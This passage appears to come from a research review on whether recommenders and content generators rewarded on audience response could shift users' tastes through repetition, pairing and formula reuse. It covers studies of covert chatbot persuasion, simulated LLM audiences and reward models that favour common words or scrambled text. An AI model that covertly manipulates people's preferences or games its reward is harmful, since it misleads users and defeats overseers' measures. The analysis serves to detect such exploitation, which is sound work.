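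The exposure equation predicts that going straight to the genre should have worked better, because each song moves a listener's taste a fixed fraction of the way toward it, and those songs were farther away. The surprise equation explains the result more easily. Strange songs push a listener away because she enjoys them less than what she usually hears, and small steps keep those disappointments small. But nine of the 30 people who began didn't finish, and some participants worked for the music-video company that supplied the data.

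In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) followed 251 Spotify users who completed four sessions over six weeks with a tool for exploring a genre they had picked. The users' most-played tracks moved somewhat closer to that genre. However, they had chosen genres they were curious about, so some might have moved that way without the tool, and every participant used it, which left no comparison group. The researchers had also asked them to listen to the tool's playlists, which could have put those songs among their most-played tracks without changing their taste.

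The largest experiment suggests that a single exposure has very little effect. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied a TikTok-like platform in India that replaced personalized feeds with random posts for 2 million randomly chosen users and left the feeds of 6 million others unchanged. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer hateful political posts but were 18% more likely to share one they saw. Kalra estimates that cutting exposure to such posts by 1% cuts sharing by only 0.16%.

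The average user in the first group viewed about 212 posts. If each post had moved the user's tastes a tenth of the way towards it (γ = 0.1), as in the two-song example, almost nothing would have remained of their original tastes. With γ = 0.001, about 81% would have remained. At that rate, song B would need more than 700 showings to catch up with A. This is only a rough guide, because political hostility may be harder to change than taste in music, and sharing a post isn't the same as liking it. But it suggests that γ = 0.1 is far too high for a quick scroll past a post.

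Even a lasting change in what people consume may not be a change in taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment with a temporary campaign on a platform whose effects continued after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from people's behavior during the campaign and kept showing them different things. In Curmei and colleagues' terms, the system's estimate of taste had changed, whether or not people's taste had. *Constructive Alignment* proposes comparing people's choices in the same fixed situation after different recommendation policies, which could help separate a change in taste from a change in the estimate. If two groups choose differently from an identical menu that the recommender can't rearrange, the difference can't come from what the system is currently showing them.

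## Which of these effects could a system rewarded on audience response exploit?

A recommender or content generator rewarded on audience response can raise its reward by finding works people already like, by offering better ones, or by changing what people like. In the third case it exploits the effects of exposure and association, whether or not anyone intended it to. It can do this only if it controls either who encounters which works and when, or what the works contain. The change in liking must also raise its reward before people get bored or leave.

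| Effect | Control needed | Time before the reward arrives | Evidence | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating a work | Schedule | Minutes to weeks | Good, but often for small effects | Satiation |
| Repeating a formula in new works | Content, or selection from a large catalogue | Weeks to years | Mixed | Liking may spread only to close copies |
| Spacing works to avoid satiation | Schedule | Days to months | Suggestive | People tire at different rates and hear works elsewhere |
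| Pairing a work with something liked | Schedule or content | Minutes to weeks | Good in general, weak for music in advertising | People usually have to notice the pairing |
| Intermittent payoff | Schedule or content | Minutes to weeks | Good for behavior, little for liking | Rivals that are reliably good |
| Training in a difficult style | Both, or a schedule and a large catalogue | Weeks to years | Good for vegetables, weak for art and music | People leave before they like it |

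The times are rough guesses based on how long the experiments took.

### What a schedule can do

The effect of repetition is the easiest to exploit, because the system needs no control over content and can measure the result quickly. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment with pictures of invented products in which each additional exposure raised attractiveness ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. If songs work the same way, a "new to you" label might remove much of the gain from repetition.

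Satiation limits this, but the system can detect it. If listeners start skipping a song after the twelfth play, a system rewarded on complete plays will learn to play it less. It would tend to repeat a song until liking peaks and then rest it. Most listeners would welcome the break, so spacing is the hardest effect in the table to call exploitation.

A recommender could also create pairings through scheduling, by always playing a new song straight after one of the listener's favorites, which may lead her to associate the two. Any liking this produces may fade once the song is played apart from the favorite, so the system would have to keep the pair together or rely on repeated plays to maintain the liking.

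Whether intermittent payoff helps a system depends on what its reward measures. Suppose a video app mixes weak clips among the good ones and its users check it more often as a result. The weak clips lower the average rating, but if the app is rewarded for the number of visits, it may gain even though nobody likes the clips more. Users may also leave for another app when they see a weak clip, so mixing them in makes most sense when good clips are scarce or expensive.

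Training people in a difficult style takes the most planning. In the earlier two-song example, a recommender would show song B only if it counted enough future ratings. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a similar purpose when they trained a recommender to lead users towards an item the platform has chosen. They give the example of a streaming service that has just bought an exclusive jazz catalogue and needs subscribers to try it. The system picks up to ten intermediate items, each close enough to the user's habits that she will probably accept it. For instance, to bring a science-fiction fan to comedy, it might suggest *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, then *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*.

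The reward depends partly on how likely she is to accept each step, and partly on how much the whole path raises her predicted interest in the target:

gain in interest = log P(target | history and path) − log P(target | history)

P is the predicted probability that she accepts the target. If the path raises P from 2% to 6%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1.

At first, each extra item added a little reward on average, so the system soon gave everyone nearly the same path, at the maximum length allowed. Hou and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average reward per step, so that length alone added no reward. The corrected system beat earlier methods on three sets of real records.

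But no user's taste changed in these tests. The predictions came from another recommender, which had learned from past behavior that people who watch several comedies often watch another. Many of those people presumably liked comedy from the start. Leading someone else through the same films might not make her want another, but the simulated reward would be the same either way.

### Recommenders compared with generators

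Unlike a recommender, a generator often can't show an audience the same work again. It can repeat a formula in new works instead, although the gain from each repetition is probably smaller. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), a survey written for machine-learning researchers, notes that the mere-exposure effect is larger for identical items than for similar ones. The smaller gain may still add up to more, because it applies to every work that shares the formula. Suppose one play of a song adds 0.1 points to a listener's rating of that song and 0.02 points to her rating of every other song with the same formula. If she later hears that song again and 50 others with the same formula, the first play will have raised her ratings of the 50 by a total of 1 point, ten times what it added to her rating of the repeated song.

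A music generator can benefit from a taste that its earlier songs created, even if it is never rewarded for creating that taste. Suppose it makes one song per request and learns from the rating of each. A rising whoosh in song 1 makes the listener slightly fonder of whooshes, which raises her rating of song 50, which also contains one. If training credits each song only with its own rating, song 1 gets no credit for the increase. But the higher rating of song 50 still trains the generator to use whooshes. The generator never has to give up a good rating now for a better one later.

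Whether a given training method would also teach a system to shape taste deliberately is a separate question, but Carroll and colleagues warn that methods that assume people's preferences are fixed can implicitly reward a system for influencing those preferences.

A service that both generates songs and decides when to play them could write a song slightly stranger than the last one, play it after a favorite, bring it back three days later, and use the listener's skips to decide how strange to make the next one. A human radio programmer could do this for a station's whole audience, but not separately for each listener.

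### How a style can repeat without a plan

When many people use the same generator, its style can become familiar even if each work appears only once. Suppose 200 writers each use the same language model to draft a story, and one reader comes across all 200 stories over a year. She will have encountered the model's style 200 times, though neither the writers nor the company that made the model planned it.

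This requires separate outputs to share a recognizable style. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for such a style in two families of small language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They compared the original models, trained only to predict text, with versions given post-training, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then used an original model from the other family to measure how unpredictable each word, or piece of a word, was on average.

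Stories from the post-trained models were 7% to 9% less surprising for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less surprising for Zephyr. The same stories also tended to be familiar to both families' trained models, with correlations of 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's. Nik Khah and Bahreini attribute much of this overlap to a shared chatbot style. Readers who switch to another company's chatbot may therefore keep seeing similar prose.

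A reader may not come to like chatbot prose through exposure. Exposure to many examples raised liking for new ones in Gordon and Holyoak's experiments, but not in those with Bohlen-Pierce melodies. Chatbot prose may also remind people of things they dislike, such as spam or homework that someone didn't bother to write themselves. The experiment measured how predictable the stories were to language models, so it can't show how readers respond.

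Selection on past responses can make a style more common even if liking for it never rises further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this happens when companies train language models on human ratings. They represent the reward as

reward = quality + α × typicality

where typicality is how probable the original model finds the text, and α is how much raters favor typical text of equal quality. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts, where raters had judged both answers in a pair equally correct. The more typical answer tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, and α came out at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model measured typicality.

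Among texts of equal quality, the probability that the trained model writes a text is then proportional to

(original probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

The number β measures how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. Suppose three endings to a story are equally good and the original model writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 3, a mild preference for the familiar leads the trained model to write them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time.

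Zhang and colleagues connect this preference to mere exposure and processing fluency, but their data don't show that either one causes it. Even when two answers are equally correct, the more typical one may be clearer and therefore more helpful. The raters were also judging an assistant's answers rather than choosing stories to enjoy. The narrowing is partly reversible. When the researchers asked models for several responses with a probability for each, the models' creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

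The same selection could happen in music without a language model. In a hypothetical example, a company tests a large batch of songs, half of them built on a familiar formula. The two halves are equally good, but familiarity raises the formula songs' ratings by 0.2 standard deviations. The company keeps the top 10% and makes the next batch with the same share of formula songs as the winners. Formula songs make up 59% of the winners in the first round and about 86% in the fifth, even if nobody at the company knows what the formula is. Real listeners might tire of the formula along the way, which would shrink or reverse its advantage.

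### Why the gains might be small

Exposure often has only a slight effect on an individual, as in Van Dessel and colleagues' large experiments, or no detectable effect, as with Smith's abstract paintings. Boredom then reduces whatever liking repetition adds.

Any one system also competes with everything else a person encounters. If a generator supplies three of the 60 songs a listener hears each day, its songs make up 5% of her listening. In the exposure equation of Curmei and colleagues, her taste ends up near the average of what she hears, so the generator can account for only about 5% of that average. A service that supplies nearly all her music would have far more influence, as would 20 generators that all learned the same formula.

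But on a large service, even a small effect can be useful. If half of all plays reach the end of the song, a rise in liking of 0.05 standard deviations would bring the share to about 52%. No listener would notice, but a service with 100 million plays a day would gain 2 million complete ones. The system can also match people better with what they already like, which may be easier. The personalized suggestions in the Spotify podcast experiment raised streaming without needing to change what people liked.

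### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an AI system can change people's minds through small, repeated, unannounced influences. It randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

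Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions of the policy by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. On the more detailed scale, the open conversation had about eleven times the effect.

This counts against the idea that a system can change people a great deal through long use alone. But the covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when its subject came up, and people may not talk to a chatbot about economic policy very often. The experiment therefore measures the system's influence in ordinary use, not the effect of each covert argument. Velez and colleagues draw a similar distinction about open persuasion. Researchers assign conversations to participants, but a chatbot can't make its users sit through one, so experiments probably overstate the political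 risk.

Taste in music could be easier to change than political opinion. Every song a music service plays is an exposure, and so a chance to change the listener's taste. Listeners usually have no opinion of a new song to defend, whereas the chatbot was arguing against a view its users already held. Listeners also don't need a reason to like a song, so there is no argument for them to reject.

Other differences suggest the opposite. An argument can give a person new facts, while the fortieth play of a song adds very little to the thirty-ninth. People can also be as loyal to a kind of music as to a party, especially if their friends share it. And an overplayed chorus becomes unpleasant in a way that a chatbot's arguments don't.

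The advantage of open persuasion may carry over to art. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, people who read an expert's interpretation of a painting came to like it more than people who saw it nine times without one. A system rewarded for getting listeners to like Boulez might therefore do better by explaining his music than by quietly adding it to their playlists.

### Simulated audiences

Testing a system on real people is slow, and bad recommendations may annoy them, so researchers increasingly use language models to simulate the audience. A system trained this way learns from the simulated audience's reactions to repetition, which may be very different from real people's.

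In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four small language models act as social-media users. Each model saw five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. In the same session, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The researchers used 100 statements in turn and collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

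| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except GPT-5-nano's for truth and importance. Bouleimen and colleagues see an illusory truth effect in Gemma, because repetition raised its truth ratings most, and something closer to a mere-exposure effect in Qwen, whose ratings rose on every scale. Llama's ratings rose slightly for truth and fell for everything else.

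A recommender rewarded on Qwen's interest ratings would learn to repeat posts, while one rewarded on GPT-5-nano's would learn to avoid repeating them, and neither would have learned this from people. The surrounding posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the statements themselves, while repetition, the choice of model and the rating scale together accounted for 6%.

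The experiment is a limited guide to taste. The models rated factual claims rather than works of art, and no scale measured liking directly. The experiment compared five exposures only with none, so it couldn't detect a rise followed by a fall. Larger models might react differently. Still, relying only on an earlier simulation could mislead someone into concluding that language models reliably copy the human effect. The simulated viewers in *SimUSER* came to favor the two genres they kept seeing and tended to rate very different genres lower.

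Boredom can be even more artificial. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulation in which each action adds a set amount of fatigue. Watching and rating a film adds 40 units when GPT-4o plays the viewer and 10 when the smaller GPT-4o-mini does. If both viewers gave up at the same total, the GPT-4o-mini viewer would last four times as long. A system that learned when to stop showing films to these viewers would have learned the fatigue values the designers chose.

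Other simulated users report boredom themselves. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) describes one system, RecoWorld, in which these reports guide the recommender. The paper also finds that in simulators of this kind, a user's activity level changes what she appears to like, which distorts her satisfaction scores. Designers intend activity level to affect only how long she browses.

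Generators can also learn from simulated audiences. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learned creative writing with rewards from another language model. If such a judge scores each story separately, with no memory of the others, it would give the tenth story about a lighthouse keeper the same score as the first, even though a human reader might be tired of the plot by then. Training on these scores would then favor whatever formula the judge scores highest, without accounting for satiation.

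Which formula the system prefers is less clear. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, which learn to predict how people would rate a response. When a prompt asked about the "best" thing, all ten tended to score common words higher than rare ones, even after the researchers accounted for common words often being more pleasant. The researchers compare this pattern to the mere-exposure effect, but the models could have learned it from raters who favor common words or from their initial training text.

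Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training, which made their models write more predictably, also made them prefer predictable stories when judging. They found little effect when they asked which story was better. The best estimate of the shift was under one percentage point for every trained judge, and even for the most different pairs of stories, the data are consistent with a shift of at most about five points. But when they asked which story was "more creative", one trained judge preferred a story's words in random order to the story itself 87% of the time. A generator that learned from that judge could be rewarded for scrambled text.

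### Signs of exploitation

If a service's regular listeners rate this year's songs a point higher than last year's, the songs may have improved, or the listeners may have grown used to a formula. People who have never used the service should also prefer this year's songs if the songs have improved, but should rate the two years about the same if the regular listeners have just grown used to the formula. Regular listeners chose to stay, though, so their tastes may have differed from newcomers' all along. A fairer test would withhold the formula from a random group of regular listeners and compare their ratings with those of the rest.

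Audience response can also rise because of better matching. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed by showing them reminders from celebrities between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and stayed higher for weeks after it ended. The researchers think many users had already wanted more celebrity videos, and the campaign allowed the recommender to detect this preference.

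The timing of a rise in response can help show whether viewers already had a taste or acquired it through exposure. Someone who always had a taste for celebrity videos should respond well to the first few. If exposure is creating the taste, her response to new videos of the same kind should start lower and build up. Researchers would have to follow the same people throughout, because if lukewarm viewers left, the average response could rise gradually without anyone's taste changing.

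Another approach is to compare a person's tastes with what they would have become without the system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes using a random recommender as the baseline and flagging large departures from it. In a simulation, a system that planned ahead scored 35% worse on this test than one that considered only the next choice. The second system still scored 40% worse than one with a penalty for shifting tastes, so considering only the next choice didn't prevent influence.

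This test would also flag a good music teacher, since a student who learns to love Webern ends up far from where a random playlist would have left her. Telling teaching from exploitation requires evidence about the listener, such as whether she notices more in the music and still endorses her new taste once she knows how she got it. Another useful sign is whether her taste extends to music that the service doesn't supply. A listener who has learned to follow jazz should be able to enjoy a jazz record from a rival's catalogue, but one who enjoys only songs with the service's own whoosh has learned something much narrower.

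The system's choices are also evidence of whether it is teaching its audience or manipulating it. A teacher and a manipulator may both play difficult songs now to get higher ratings later, but they would choose the songs for different reasons. Suppose a service has been leading subscribers towards jazz, on which it pays low royalties. The royalties for jazz then rise, and the service starts leading similar subscribers towards ambient music instead. If the subscribers' interests and responses haven't changed, the low royalties explain the earlier choice of jazz better than an aim to educate them does.
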